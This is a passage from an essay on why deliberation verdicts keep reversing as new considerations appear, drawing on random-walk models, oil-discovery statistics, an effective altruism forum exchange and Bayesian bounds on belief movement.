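We can see why by plotting the present total on the horizontal axis and the total still to come on the vertical axis, each measured in its own standard deviations. The possible outcomes scatter equally in all directions around the centre. The present verdict is positive to the right of a vertical line through the centre. The final verdict is positive to the right of a second line through the centre, tilted from the vertical by an angle whose cosine is √*f*. The verdicts disagree only in the two wedges between the lines, which make up arccos(√*f*)/π of the full circle.

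| Share of variance found | Chance that the final verdict differs | Chance of at least one more flip |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 40% | 80% |
| 0.25 | 33% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 17% | 33% |
| 0.9 | 10% | 20% |
| 0.99 | 3% | 6% |

The chance of at least one more flip is twice the chance that the side now behind finishes ahead, because once the two sides draw level, each is equally likely to finish ahead.

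The chance that the final verdict will differ from the present one falls slowly as someone finds more of the variance. Someone who has found nine tenths of it still has a one in ten chance of ending up with the opposite verdict, and she would have to find about 97.6% to bring that chance below 5%. If the supply of equally large considerations is endless, *f* is zero however many she has found, and her present verdict predicts the final one no better than a coin toss.

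These figures are averages for someone who knows *f* but not how far ahead the leading side is. A reasoner who knows the lead should use it. In the voting ladder, the verdict was "vote" at both +$470 and +$50. If the considerations the voter hasn't found have a combined standard deviation of $200, the chance that they leave her with the opposite verdict is about 1% at +$470 and 40% at +$50.

The formula becomes less accurate when a few considerations dominate. If the *n*th consideration has size 1/*n*, the first ten account for 94% of the variance, and the formula gives an 8% chance that the final verdict will differ from the verdict after those ten. The true figure is about 6%. When the tails are as heavy as in the example where one consideration outweighs all the rest, the variance is infinite, so *f* is undefined and we have to count considerations instead. The chance of a different final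 verdict is then half the share of considerations not yet found, because the verdict changes only if the largest one is among them and opposes the current verdict. That gives 5% when nine tenths have been found and 37.5% when only a quarter have.

A larger problem is that nobody can measure *f* directly, because it depends on considerations that people haven't discovered. We can use the formula to work out what someone who claims to have found most of the variance should conclude, but it isn't evidence for the claim.

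### When the considerations lean one way

So far each consideration has been equally likely to favour either side. If the considerations lean even slightly towards one side, the verdict settles without any reduction in size. Suppose they all have a size of 1 and each favours the action with probability *p*. The total then drifts steadily in one direction, and the expected number of flips over an endless ladder is

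(1 − *d*)/(2*d*), where *d* = |2*p* − 1|

At 60%, this comes to only 2 flips. At 55% it is 4.5, and at 51% it is 24.5.

Clauset and colleagues find the same kind of upper limit for unequal teams, and show that the last lead change then tends to come earlier in the game. The estimate of value behaves differently from the verdict. If the *n*th consideration has size 1/*n* and a coin toss decides its sign, the total converges, but ThatsMaths' *Random Harmonic Series* (2016) explains that the total grows without limit if the signs favour one side.

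On many practical questions, the considerations quite plausibly lean one way. If an action is much better than the alternative, we might expect most considerations to favor it. But the reasoner doesn't know in advance which way they lean, and if the verdict has already reversed several times, she has some evidence that the lean is weak.

### Do considerations arrive at random?

The model also assumes that considerations are independent, and many aren't. Several arguments about hardware depend on the premise that faster chips would bring AI sooner, so evidence against that premise would weaken them all at once. Suppose 100 considerations of equal size fall into ten groups of ten, and all ten in a group have the same sign. The ladder then behaves like one with ten large rungs. The expected number of flips falls from about 3.5 to less than one, but each group moves the total ten times as far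 as a single consideration would. A reasoner who counts every consideration as a separate piece of evidence will overestimate how much she knows.

Undercutting rungs break the assumption in another way. When the voter learns that her judgement is no better than a coin toss, she subtracts the $500 she had already counted. This enters the running total as a new consideration of −$500, but its size and sign depend entirely on the earlier consideration. If each argument in a chain defeats the one before it, the signs alternate because of how the chain is built, not by chance.

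Strict alternation is unlikely if the signs are independent. For the verdict to flip at every rung, each consideration has to oppose the one before. Bostrom's voting ladder has ten rungs, so after the first, nine coin tosses in a row would have to come out the right way, and the chance of that is at most 1 in 512. For the seven-rung nanotechnology ladder, the chance is at most 1 in 64.

The content of the rungs suggests that the voting ladder keeps reversing because people look for a reply to the latest argument. Rungs four to six are all about how well people judge the candidates, with the fifth answering the fourth and the sixth answering the fifth. Someone sampling considerations about voting at random would be unlikely to find these three in a row. Luck is a weaker explanation, though someone looking for ladders that reverse often, as Bostrom was, might well find one such run by chance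 among 500 topics.

The hardware ladder looks more like a random sequence. Six of its eight considerations favour a particular pace, in the order faster, slower, slower, slower, faster, slower. The direction changes three times out of a possible five, and coin tosses would average two and a half changes. Six considerations are too few to prove anything, but they fit the idea that strict alternation comes from the way people search for considerations.

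Alternation also isn't enough to produce a ladder. If each alternating consideration is smaller than the one before, the verdict never flips. For instance, sizes of 1, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.4 give running totals of 1, 0.3, 0.8 and 0.4. A reply reverses the verdict only if it is larger than the current lead, so people who keep reversing the verdict may also be passing over smaller considerations that would have left it unchanged.

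Always looking for a reply to the last reason can make a lopsided question look balanced. Suppose there are 60 reasons for an action and 40 against, all of equal weight. Someone who searches neutrally and finds 80 of them will on average have 48 for and 32 against, a lead of 16, and about 19 times out of 20 the lead will be between 8 and 24. Someone who always looks for a reply will have 40 for and 40 against. She might reasonably think the question is hopeless, but the 20 reasons she hasn't found all support the action.

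The opposite habit is no better. Someone who looks only for support for her current verdict might happen to start with a reason against, collect all 40 reasons against, and then need 41 reasons in favor before her verdict changed. Her record would show a long period of agreement that came from her method and not from the question.

A moderate tendency to alternate does less harm. In basketball, the team that has just scored scores next only 36% of the time. Clauset and colleagues found that this raises the number of lead changes by about a third but hardly affects when the last one happens. Alternation reduces the typical movement of the score by the same proportion before and after any given moment, so the share of the variance that comes before that moment stays the same. The formula for the final verdict might therefore still roughly hold if considerations had a mild tendency to oppose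 the one before. But Bostrom's ladders alternate far more strictly than basketball scores. Even if each consideration had a 64% chance of opposing the one before, as in basketball, nine in a row would do so less than 2% of the time.

### Why a tally is not an estimate

A running total counts only the considerations the reasoner has found, while a rational estimate of an action's value also allows for those she might still find. If future considerations are like fair coin tosses, they average zero, so the total and the estimate are the same. The two differ whenever she can predict which way the next consideration will go.

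Suppose someone's tally runs +1, 0, +1, 0 and she has noticed the pattern. At +1 she expects the next consideration to count against the action, so she should lower her estimate before she finds it. If she expects the pattern to continue and has no idea on which rung it will stop, her estimate should stay at +½ while the tally keeps alternating. A rational estimate never changes in a predictable direction, which makes it what mathematicians call a martingale.

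The estimate of the final tally can also be further from zero than the current tally. Suppose a reasoner thinks that considerations lean 60–40 towards one side, but starts with no idea which side. Each consideration in favour multiplies the odds that the lean is favourable by 60/40, or 1.5, and each one against divides them by 1.5. If her tally is 4 in favour, the odds are 1.5⁴, or about 5 to 1. If she expects to find 50 more considerations, they should add about 6.7 on average, so her estimate of the final tally should be about 10.7.

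Her credence also moves more smoothly than her verdict. At a tally of +1, she assigns a 60% probability to a favourable lean, and at −1 she assigns it 40%. Her verdict reverses between the two tallies, but she isn't confident in it at either one.

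## Whether the largest considerations are found first

A verdict eventually stops flipping if successive considerations shrink fast enough, and there is a simple argument that they do. Large considerations are easier to notice, so people tend to find them early. The ones found later are therefore smaller, and eventually too small to reverse the verdict.

Each step of this argument can fail. A consideration may be both enormous and hard to think of. If the supply of large considerations is endless, finding some of them early doesn't make the later ones smaller. And even if sizes shrink, they may shrink too slowly for the flips to end, as in the random walk with sizes of 1/√*n*.

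### Discovery in proportion to size

Geologists have a similar problem when they estimate how much oil is left to find, because they have seen only the deposits already discovered. *Statistical Issues in the Assessment of Undiscovered Oil and Gas Resources* (Kaufman, 1992) reviews the models they use. In the model Kaufman and two colleagues proposed in 1975, a region contains a fixed number of deposits, and each deposit's chance of being discovered next is its size divided by the total size of all the undiscovered deposits. Statisticians call this successive sampling.

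Suppose a question has five considerations, with sizes 8, 4, 2, 1 and 1, and the reasoner's chance of finding each remaining one next is proportional to its size. The sizes add up to 16, so she finds the 8 first half the time, compared with one time in five if she searched blindly. The variances are the squares of the sizes. They add up to 86, and the largest consideration contributes 64 of that. Her first find therefore accounts for 43% of the variance on average, against 20% under blind search. After two finds, the figures are 72% and 40%.

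A more general version of the model raises each size to a power before calculating the chances. A power of 0 gives blind search, and as the power grows, the order of discovery approaches strict order of size, largest first. A negative power makes the largest considerations the hardest to find, which would be strange for oil but may suit arguments.

| Power | Largest found first | Largest found last | Variance in first find | Final verdict opposite to the first |
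|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 74% | Under 0.1% | 59% | 11% |
| 1 (in proportion to size) | 50% | 0.8% | 43% | 22% |
| 0 (blind search) | 20% | 20% | 20% | 35% |
| −1 (largest hardest to find) | 4% | 59% | 6% | 42% |

The last column assumes that a coin toss decides the sign of each consideration. The 8 is as large as the other four together, so once the reasoner has found it, the rest can at most cancel it out. With a power of −1, she will usually find the 8 last. Just before then, she will have found four fifths of the considerations, but they account for only 26% of the variance.

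With a power of 1, the average size of the considerations found falls from 5.4 for the first to 1.3 for the fifth, but only because the search uses up the large ones. If there were a million considerations of each size, the hundredth one found would still average about 5.4, and the verdict would keep flipping. The argument for convergence therefore requires that large considerations be limited in number as well as likely to be found early, and their being likely to be found early is no evidence that their number is limited.

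### Oil fields, asteroids and new species

*Observed oil and gas field size distributions* (1988) cites strong evidence that oil explorers find larger fields earlier than they would by random sampling. Field sizes are also extremely unequal. According to Oil & Gas Journal's *Giant US oil fields evaluated by trap type, reservoir parameters, other properties* (2000), 362 of the more than 31,000 oil fields in the United States had produced 60% of the country's oil.

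A forecast for Nigeria suggests how fast the returns can fall. By the late 1980s, companies had drilled 825 exploratory wells there. *Forecasting petroleum discoveries in sparsely drilled areas* (1988) predicted that another 825 would find 68% less petroleum per well. If so, the first 825 wells would account for about three quarters of the total, but the next 825 would still find the equivalent of 8.5 billion barrels of oil.

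Asteroids follow the pattern even more closely. Arbesman (2009), in *Quantifying the Ease of Scientific Discovery*, calculated the average diameter of the minor planets discovered each year from 1802 to 2008. It fell by about 2.5% a year, halving every 28 years, and this steady decline accounts for 93% of the variation between years. The average weight of newly described mammals fell at almost the same rate, but that decline accounts for only 31% of the variation.

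Mammals may fit less well because a zoologist has to be in the right place to see one, however large it is. *The patterns of vascular plant discoveries in China* provides some support for this. Botanists there tended to find widespread species sooner than rare ones, but a plant's latitude and longitude made more difference than the size of its range. *Taxonomic description curves of major lineages* (Schellenberger Costa, Freiberg and Wirth, 2025) compares 47 groups of organisms, from single-celled algae to vertebrates. Biologists described the larger-bodied groups earlier, but where a group lives and how hard that region is to reach also mattered.

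Considerations are probably more like mammals than asteroids in how their size affects when they are found. Larger asteroids tend to be found first because they are brighter and astronomers can survey the whole sky. Higher stakes don't make an argument about the distant future easier to notice, and people tend to look for arguments in subjects they already know.

A reasoner who notices that new considerations are getting smaller also needs to ask how many are being found. If their sizes fell by 2.5% a year, as the asteroids' diameters did, the variance of each would fall by about 5% a year. But if more people joined the search and the number found each year grew by 5%, the total variance added each year would stay about the same. Astronomers did find asteroids in rapidly growing numbers while the average size fell.

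### Where the comparison with oil breaks down

Kaufman notes that geologists know a deposit's size precisely only late in its productive life. We may never know the size of a consideration that precisely, and it can change when someone finds another consideration. For example, the voter valued her hour at $30 until she considered what else an astute person might do with it.

Geologists also struggle to estimate what remains. In 1989 the US government's estimates of the country's undiscovered oil and gas were about 33% and 41% lower than its 1981 estimates, though companies had drilled over three million wells by then. Such estimates also depend on assumptions about how discovery works. *Has the Largest Field Been Discovered Yet?* finds that two assessment systems predict a substantially different number and sizes of remaining deposits when they drop the assumption that a deposit's chance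 of being discovered is proportional to its size. Someone estimating the undiscovered considerations about economic growth has far less evidence than geologists do.

The most important difference is in the boundaries of the search. Kaufman's model applies to a "play", a group of geologically similar places where oil might be. Within a play, explorers tend to find the big deposits early, but a new play opens when someone learns to drill deeper or further out to sea. *Forecasting petroleum discoveries in sparsely drilled areas* warns that methods based on declining returns have trouble when the area being explored is expanding. Mixing several plays can also badly distort an estimate of how strongly a deposit's size affects its discovery.

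A rung on a new scale is like a new play. Suppose our reasoner has found all five considerations, and the last few were small. Someone then points out an effect on a scale she had never considered, which brings five more considerations with sizes 80, 40, 20, 10 and 10. Her first five now account for only 1% of the variance, and the chance that her verdict ends up reversed is about 47%. The decline in size from 8 to 1 was real, but it was evidence only about what remained in the first play.

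### The pessimistic induction

The history of ideas gives some reason to expect large considerations to be found late. In defending longtermism, the view that the effects of our actions on the far future matter most, the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill imagine longtermists in the Middle Ages. These people might have tried to improve the future by spreading Christianity, perhaps by violence. They probably would not have thought of the benefits of science, or of the enormous value of bringing the scientific and industrial revolutions forward. If we are in a similar position, the largest consideration about our own choices may be one we can't yet conceive of.

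Anthony DiGiovanni, who has written a series of essays on unawareness, turns this into a general argument that people trying to improve the world as a whole should expect to discover more considerations that reverse their verdicts, because they have repeatedly done so before. He calls this a pessimistic induction and uses it as part of his case for suspending judgement about which actions are best for the far future.

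He also describes how a typical effective altruist's scale of concern grows. She begins with global poverty, then learns that farmed animals outnumber people, that wild animals greatly outnumber farmed ones, and that the beings who might live in the far future outnumber all those alive now. Finally, she considers that her choices might be linked to those of similar reasoners elsewhere in the universe or beyond it, whose numbers could be greater still. In this story the largest considerations come last, as in the bottom row of the table.

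But this is the order in which one person meets the ideas, which may differ from the order in which humanity found them. People usually start learning a subject with what is familiar. A student who reads about poverty in her first year and the far future in her third has discovered neither, and a course that taught them in the opposite order would reverse the pattern. To learn whether people find the largest scales last, we would need to know when someone first proposed each one.

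The size of a consideration depends on how many beings an action might affect, how much it would affect each and how likely the effect is, so a larger population doesn't always mean a larger consideration. If a new scale has a million times as many beings but the action's expected effect on each is ten million times smaller, the new consideration is a tenth as large as the old one. The new consideration may also favour the same action as the old one. If each new scale were equally likely to favour either side and outweighed everything before it, the four steps from poverty to the wider universe would produce two flips on average.

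The last step could reverse a verdict. People whose priority is to reduce suffering may think preventing human extinction is bad, because a surviving humanity could spread suffering through space. But on some views about cooperation with distant civilisations, preventing extinction would reduce suffering overall. In *AMA* (Tremlett and DiGiovanni, 2026), a question-and-answer thread on the Effective Altruism Forum, Elias Schmied wrote that he wasn't sure he knew of any past case in which this kind of reasoning had reversed a verdict.

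### How clear were the past reversals?

In July 2026, Ben West asked DiGiovanni in the same thread for his clearest example of a sign flip. West wanted a case in which people had been confident of one verdict, met a new consideration, and become confident of the opposite one. He didn't think DiGiovanni's published examples qualified. One was early work to raise awareness of AI's dangers, which may have backfired by encouraging people to found AI companies. West guessed that most of those involved had always thought the work might do either good or harm.

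DiGiovanni replied that this set the bar too high. If a very uncertain person thinks an action is good on balance, and a new consideration makes her think it is bad on balance, her original verdict was not robust. He offered the small-animal replacement problem as an example that might meet West's standard. Someone persuades people to eat less beef for the sake of animals, then realises that they may eat chicken instead. Because chickens are much smaller, more animals may suffer.

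A numerical example shows how the two standards differ. Suppose a reasoner estimates an action's value at +10, with a standard deviation of 100, and a new consideration worth −20 moves her estimate to −10. Her verdict has flipped, but her credence that the action is good has fallen only from 54% to 46%. If her standard deviation had been 4, the same change would have lowered her credence from 99% to 1%. West is asking for cases of the second kind, which would show that people had been badly overconfident, whereas the first kind shows only that a verdict was as fragile as a careful person would have judged it to be.

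Both kinds count when judging whether a ladder settles, because each reverses the recommended action. But small changes to a nearly balanced estimate are no evidence that the largest considerations come late. The +10 could turn negative even if the reasoner had already found every large consideration and they happened to cancel out.

West also objected that people had already known about these considerations. In 2011 Bostrom coined the phrase "attention hazard" for the danger of drawing attention to something harmful. West thought he had first seen the animal replacement problem in a 2007 post by Brian Tomasik. West believed people had misjudged the size of a known risk. DiGiovanni answered that they had perhaps been aware of the risk only in broad terms, without seeing the particular ways things could go wrong, and so had given it too little weight.

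This matters for the order of discovery. If the date that counts is when somebody first mentioned the replacement problem, people found it early. If it is when advocates first gave the problem its proper weight, they may have found it late. Either way, a large consideration did little for a while because people thought it was small. The oil model has no equivalent of this, since a company that strikes a giant field doesn't leave it alone for ten years because it looks like a puddle. (It might underestimate it at first.)

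In West's experience, the discussion had settled down. When he joined the effective altruism movement, people talked a lot about crucial considerations and about finding an important cause that everyone had missed. By 2026 they had mostly stopped, and their discussions seemed to him like more precise versions of the ones from 2016. He admitted that the movement might be bad at this research, or that the next big surprise might not have arrived yet. If people have stopped looking, though, a lack of discoveries is only weak evidence that little remains to be found.

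Another participant, posting as mal_graham, thought the movement was too young for a fair test and suggested looking back a thousand years. mal_graham's example was gunpowder, which alchemists may have developed while searching for eternal life, with no idea of guns. West found such cases less compelling than they first appear, because research on how historical effects persist generally finds weaker effects than people imagine. But he agreed that a shortage of past flips wouldn't rule out future ones.

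### Remembered reversals are a selected sample

A list of past reversals leaves out the verdicts that stood. Suppose a community reached 200 verdicts and later reversed ten of them, or 5%. People remember all ten reversals, because reversals make good stories, but only about four of the 190 verdicts that stood. From what they remember, they may conclude that some 70% of verdicts get reversed.

Some of the 190 surviving verdicts may be recent, and others may be wrong in ways nobody has noticed, so if we count them all as permanent successes, we will underestimate how often verdicts fail. Medical researchers deal with the same problem when some patients are still alive at the end of a trial. Their methods can allow for how long each verdict has been exposed to criticism, but not for mistakes that nobody will ever find.

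*Observed oil and gas field size distributions* points out that companies may not develop or report small fields that wouldn't be profitable. Similarly, people rarely write down considerations too small to affect the verdict. This bias can hide a decline in size. If someone finds considerations of size 8, 4, 2, 1 and 1, in that order, but records only those above 3, the record shows only the 8 and the 4.

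### What a dated record would have to show

To test properly whether the largest considerations are found first, researchers would need to choose a set of questions before knowing how often the verdict on each had flipped. For each question, they would collect all the considerations they could find, including those that changed nothing, and record when each was first stated and when people first gave it serious weight. Judges who didn't know the dates would then estimate the size of each consideration. Researchers would also need to estimate how many people were searching, much as some oil models account for dry wells.

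A study of whether the largest considerations are found first wouldn't have to be very big. Suppose researchers had twenty questions, each with five considerations of sizes 8, 4, 2, 1 and 1. The largest would come first in about four of the questions if search were blind to size, and in about ten if the chance of finding a consideration first were proportional to its size. If the largest came first in eight or more, blind search would be an unlikely explanation, because it would produce a count that high only 3% of the time, compared with 87% for search in proportion to size.

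The sizes of real considerations would be much harder to judge, and the record could include only considerations that people had already found. If the largest consideration on a question was still missing, the researchers would mistake the second largest for it. Using old questions would reduce this problem, because people have had longer to find what was missing, but we may not learn much about decisions that affect the next billion years from decisions about a medieval harvest. Even if sizes had fallen, no finite record could prove that they would keep falling fast enough.

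Nobody appears to have compiled such a record. The evidence from oil and asteroids makes it reasonable to expect that people will find many of the large considerations in a familiar subject early, but it gives much less reason to think they have already found the right subjects.

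## How often a rational reasoner should change its mind

It is hard to estimate how many large considerations remain undiscovered, but there are limits on how often a rational person's opinion can reverse. These limits apply to a Bayesian, someone who assigns a probability to every possibility and revises it by the rules of probability as evidence arrives. They hold whatever the evidence is, but only for the probability she assigns to one fixed claim, for example that voting would be the better choice once she had counted every consideration.

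### No predictable change

A Bayesian's credence is a martingale, meaning that her credence today equals the average of the credences she might hold tomorrow, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose a juror thinks there is a 60% chance that tomorrow's witness will support the defendant's alibi, which would put her credence in his guilt at 0.2, and a 40% chance that the witness will contradict it, which would put it at 0.7. Her credence today should be 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.7, or 0.4. If it is only 0.3, she expects to be more confident in his guilt tomorrow, so she should be more confident now.

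This forbids a change that is predictable on average, but it allows surprises, and it allows a reasoner to know which direction is more likely. Carlsmith (2023), in *Predictable updating about AI risk*, describes someone with a 42% credence in an AI catastrophe who thinks it 80% likely that the next powerful model will make her more worried. She is consistent if, for instance, her credence would rise to 50% in that case and fall to 10% otherwise, because the 8-point rise and the 32-point fall cancel when weighted by their probabilities.

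The averaging also limits how likely large changes are. As Carlsmith points out, you should never think it more than 50% likely that your credence will later double. If you did, the average of your future credences would be above your present one, because a credence can't fall below zero to compensate. More generally, the chance that your credence will rise from *p* to at least *q* is at most *p*/*q*. A fall in your credence in a claim is an equal rise in your credence that the claim is false, so the chance of a fall from *p* to *q* or lower is at most (1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*).

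In the exchange about past sign flips, West wanted cases in which people had gone from confidence in one verdict to confidence in its opposite. A Bayesian who is 99% sure of something has at most a one in 99 chance of ever falling to 1%. If the members of a community fell that far on a tenth of its questions, they would have been badly overconfident.

### The movement budget

The central result of *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, by Augenblick and Rabin (2019), is that a Bayesian's expected belief movement equals the expected fall in her uncertainty. They define movement as the sum of the squared changes in a credence over time, and uncertainty as *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.25 at a credence of 0.5, 0.21 at 0.7 or 0.3, and zero at certainty.

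We can check this for one step, from a credence of *p* today to an unknown credence of *q* tomorrow. The squared change is

(*q* − *p*)² = *q*² − 2*pq* + *p*²

Since *q* is equal to *p* on average, the middle term averages −2*p*², and the whole expression averages the mean of *q*² minus *p*². The fall in uncertainty is

*p*(1 − *p*) − *q*(1 − *q*) = *p* − *q* + *q*² − *p*²

Here *p* − *q* averages zero, which again leaves the mean of *q*² minus *p*². The two sides match at every step, so their totals also match.

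If the reasoner will eventually learn the truth, her uncertainty ends at zero, so her expected movement equals her initial uncertainty. Augenblick and Rabin illustrate this with the claim that two coin tosses will both land heads, in which her credence starts at 0.25. If the first toss is tails, her credence drops to 0, a movement of 1/16. If it is heads, her credence rises to 0.5 and then goes to 0 or 1, a total movement of 1/16 + 1/4 = 5/16. The two cases are equally likely, so the expected movement is 3/16, which equals the initial uncertainty of 0.25 × 0.75.

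If a credence starts at 0.5, the squares of its changes should therefore add up to at most 0.25 on average. Each swing between 0.3 and 0.7 adds 0.4², or 0.16, so a rational reasoner should make fewer than two such swings on average.

A rational reasoner can make many more small changes than large ones, because the limit applies to the squares of the changes. According to *You should update by +-1% on AI doom surprisingly frequently*, a credence that starts at 50% takes an average of 2,500 steps to reach certainty if it moves one percentage point at a time, but only 25 if it moves ten points at a time. One of its readers reported that his credence was moving by five points every one to three weeks, mostly because of further thought rather than new facts. The limit allows about 100 changes of that size, or ten a year if the question takes ten years to settle, so he concluded that he was changing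 his mind too much.

His calculation assumes that evidence arrives evenly, which it often doesn't. Another participant imagined someone with a 50% credence in a catastrophe that could strike without warning at any time in the next ten years. Her credence would fall by about a tenth of a percentage point each week that nothing happened, and jump to 100% if the catastrophe came. She might never change her credence by a full point in an ordinary week, but she would still be using the same budget.

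### What one path can show

Suppose a reasoner's credence goes 0.5, 0.7, 0.3, 0.7, 0.3. The first change adds 0.04 to her movement and the other three add 0.16 each, for a total of 0.52. Her uncertainty has fallen by 0.04, from 0.25 to 0.21. Her movement is thirteen times her reduction in uncertainty, while for a rational reasoner the two would be equal on average.

But the identity holds only on average, so a perfect Bayesian can follow this path after a misleading run of evidence. If movement is never negative and averages 0.25, it can reach 0.52 in up to 48% of cases. For a credence that starts at 0.5, Augenblick and Rabin prove that total movement exceeds about 2.07 at most 5% of the time, and they suspect the true cut-off is closer to 1.31. Movement of 0.52 is well below both figures.

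The order of the changes is more informative than their total. After a Bayesian's credence first reaches 0.7, each of the three full swings has at most a 3/7 chance of happening. The chance of three full swings in a row is therefore at most 8%, even counting the mirror-image path that begins by falling to 0.3. Someone who overreacts to evidence might make three swings much more often, and Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) find in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* that people do infer too much from weak evidence.

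Suppose we start out 90% sure that the reasoner is rational, and suppose an overreactor would follow such a path half the time. After seeing the path, we could still be 59% sure that she is rational. The path is evidence against her rationality, but we would need to see her credences on other questions to say much more.

A path with very little movement is even weaker evidence. Augenblick and Rabin describe a politician who will win unless he makes a gaffe before election day. Suppose he has an even chance of getting through a 100-day campaign without one. If he does, an observer's credence that he will win rises gradually from 0.5 to 1. Her total movement is only about 0.003 while her uncertainty falls by 0.25, even though she has updated correctly. In the other half of cases, a gaffe suddenly drops her credence to zero, and these large drops raise the average movement to 0.25.

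### Large swings must end

The limit on repeated swings comes from older work in probability theory. Leike and Hutter (2014), in *Indefinitely Oscillating Martingales*, discuss two results about martingales that move back and forth between two fixed levels. Joseph Doob's upcrossing inequality limits the average number of upward crossings, and Lester Dubins's inequality limits the chance of many upward crossings.

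Doob's inequality is easiest to understand as a bet. Suppose a contract pays $1 if a claim is true, and its price always equals a Bayesian's credence, which is now 0.7. A trader buys whenever the price falls to 30 cents and sells if it gets back to 70. Each completed rise earns her 40 cents. She loses money only if the claim turns out to be false while she holds the contract. She then loses 30 cents, and the chance of this is at most 0.3, so her expected loss is at most 9 cents. The price is a martingale, so nobody can expect to profit from trading it, and the completed rises can earn her at most 9 cents on average. At 40 cents each, there can be at most 0.225 of these rises on average.

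A second trader does the reverse, selling at 70 cents and buying back at 30. She loses 30 cents if the claim is true, which has a chance of 0.7, so the average number of falls is at most 21/40, or 0.525. Rises and falls together average at most 0.75 full swings. Bender and Ferrando (2026), in *Optional Stopping for Superhedging Supermartingales*, prove a version of Dubins's inequality from trading costs alone, without using probabilities.

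For the chance of a long series of swings, we can multiply the limits on single changes. From 0.7, a fall to 0.3 has a chance of at most 0.3/0.7, or 3/7, and so does a rise back to 0.7. Four swings in a row therefore have a chance of at most (3/7)⁴, or about 3.4%. Davis (2013), in *Bounding changes in probability over time*, uses this method to show that *n* swings of size α have a chance of at most

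((1 − α)/(1 + α))ⁿ

when *n* is even. He doesn't assume that the pieces of evidence are independent of one another.

Dubins's inequality alone would allow four swings with a probability of up to 18%, because it limits only the two rises. Leike and Hutter explain that it covers any martingale that can't go below zero, and that some of these are almost certain to fall. A credence also can't go above one, so its falls are limited too.

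No stricter limit is possible, because some evidence produces exactly these chances. Augenblick and Rabin imagine two politicians who take turns risking a gaffe, and the first to make one loses. If each turn carries a 4/7 chance of a gaffe, whoever is about to take a turn has a 0.3 chance of winning. If he avoids a gaffe, his chance rises to 0.7, because his opponent must take the next turn. An observer's credence that a particular politician will win therefore alternates between 0.3 and 0.7 until one of them makes a gaffe.

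The table applies the same limits to swings of other sizes, for a credence that starts at the upper level.

| Swing between | Movement per swing | Highest chance of four in a row | Highest average number of swings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 and 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.02% | 0.125 |
| 0.3 and 0.7 | 0.16 | 3.4% | 0.75 |
| 0.45 and 0.55 | 0.01 | 45% | 4.5 |
| 0.49 and 0.51 | 0.0004 | 85% | 24.5 |

The chance that a Bayesian makes *n* swings of any fixed size in a row shrinks towards zero as *n* grows, so the large swings must end. The inequalities can't be used to predict when the last one will happen, because the evidence may arrive slowly.

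Bostrom's voting ladder has nine reversals. A Bayesian's credence that voting is better would have at most a one in 2,000 chance of swinging between 0.3 and 0.7 at all nine. For swings between 0.45 and 0.55, the chance could be as high as 16%. Someone who feels fairly sure of the verdict at each rung of a ladder like this is probably overconfident.

A person whose credence shifts with her mood can also exceed the limit. A reader of Carlsmith's essay considered a person who expects her credence to go from 20% to 30% and back ten times. For a rational reasoner, each rise has a probability of at most 2/3 and each return at most 7/8, so the probability of all ten round trips is at most about half a percent. If she expects to feel one way on Monday and the other on Thursday for the rest of the year, she should settle on a credence in between.

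### Verdicts that flip on small changes

A verdict can flip many times without any large change in credence. In the invented figures for the voting ladder, the voter should vote if her credence that she has picked the better candidate is above 0.53. A fall from 0.54 to 0.52 reverses the verdict and uses only 0.0004 of her budget. A Bayesian who starts at 0.54 could make up to about 24 such reversals on average.

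The example of the two politicians can produce far more changes of mind. If each turn carries a one in 1,000 chance of a gaffe, an observer's credence that the first politician will win alternates between just below and just above one half. The alternation has a 90% chance of lasting at least 100 turns. If she always backs the likelier winner, she changes her mind after every turn, and the 100 changes together use about 0.00003 of her budget.

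Such reversals can even go on for ever. Leike and Hutter construct pairs of theories about an endless stream of data for which a reasoner who always prefers the better-supported theory will never stop switching between them, with a probability as close to 1 as they like. This is consistent with Doob's result because the swings in her credence shrink. If she starts with equal credence in the two theories, her credence in each settles at one half even as she keeps switching. As with estimates that shrink towards zero, the switching is fairly harmless if only the choice between the theories matters.

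### Expected values and stakes of unknown size

The estimates on a deliberation ladder are usually expected values, which can fall outside the range from 0 to 1. Augenblick and Rabin show that an expected value also has a movement budget, equal to the variance of the values it might turn out to have. The reasoner from the discussion of past sign flips estimated an action's value at +10 with a standard deviation of 100, so her budget is 100², or 10,000. A swing between +10 and −10 uses 400 of it, and by Doob's inequality she can make at most about 4.5 such swings on average. A swing between +100 and −100 would use 40,000, so she has less than a one in four chance of making one.

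If she doesn't know how large the stakes might be, she has no limit against which to check how much her estimates move. Augenblick and Rabin describe an expected value that bounces between 0.01 and 0.99 a hundred times. This is nearly impossible if the final value must be 0 or 1, but it can be almost certain if the final value might be ten billion in either direction. A tiny chance of an enormous gain balances each fall, and a tiny chance of an enormous loss balances each rise. If we subtract 0.5 from all the figures, the expected value moves between -0.49 and 0.49, so the verdict reverses every time.

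New-scale rungs can behave like this. Suppose each consideration on a finite ladder outweighs all the earlier ones combined, and a coin toss decides its sign. A reasoner who knows this should keep her credence that the final verdict will be positive at one half until the last consideration arrives, even as her estimate switches between positive and negative. The limits on credences therefore give her reason not to be confident in her current verdict, but they don't guarantee that it will stop reversing.

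They also assume that she had considered every possibility from the start. Today's credence can be the average of her possible credences tomorrow only if she has already given a probability to everything she might learn by then. A voter who had never thought about how her friends would react if she stayed at home had no such probability, so the martingale property doesn't limit how far her credence may move when the idea occurs to her. An ideal Bayesian would also have worked out every argument that follows from what she already knows, and most rungs on a deliberation ladder are such arguments.

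## What tests of belief movement have found

On average, a Bayesian's belief movement equals the fall in her uncertainty, so researchers can test whether people revise their credences rationally even when the researchers don't know what evidence those people saw. If movement regularly exceeds the fall in uncertainty, people are changing their minds too much, and the surplus is called excess movement. Augenblick and Rabin looked for it in three large data sets: forecasts by volunteers, a website's running estimates of who would win baseball games, and prices in a betting market.

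### Forecasters, baseball and a betting market

The volunteers came from professional societies, research centres and alumni associations. Between 2011 and 2014, 3,408 of them gave probabilities for 291 geopolitical events. Each followed about 55 events on average, for a total of roughly 187,000 series of probabilities. Most series had about two reports, and Augenblick and Rabin added the outcome to the end of each series.

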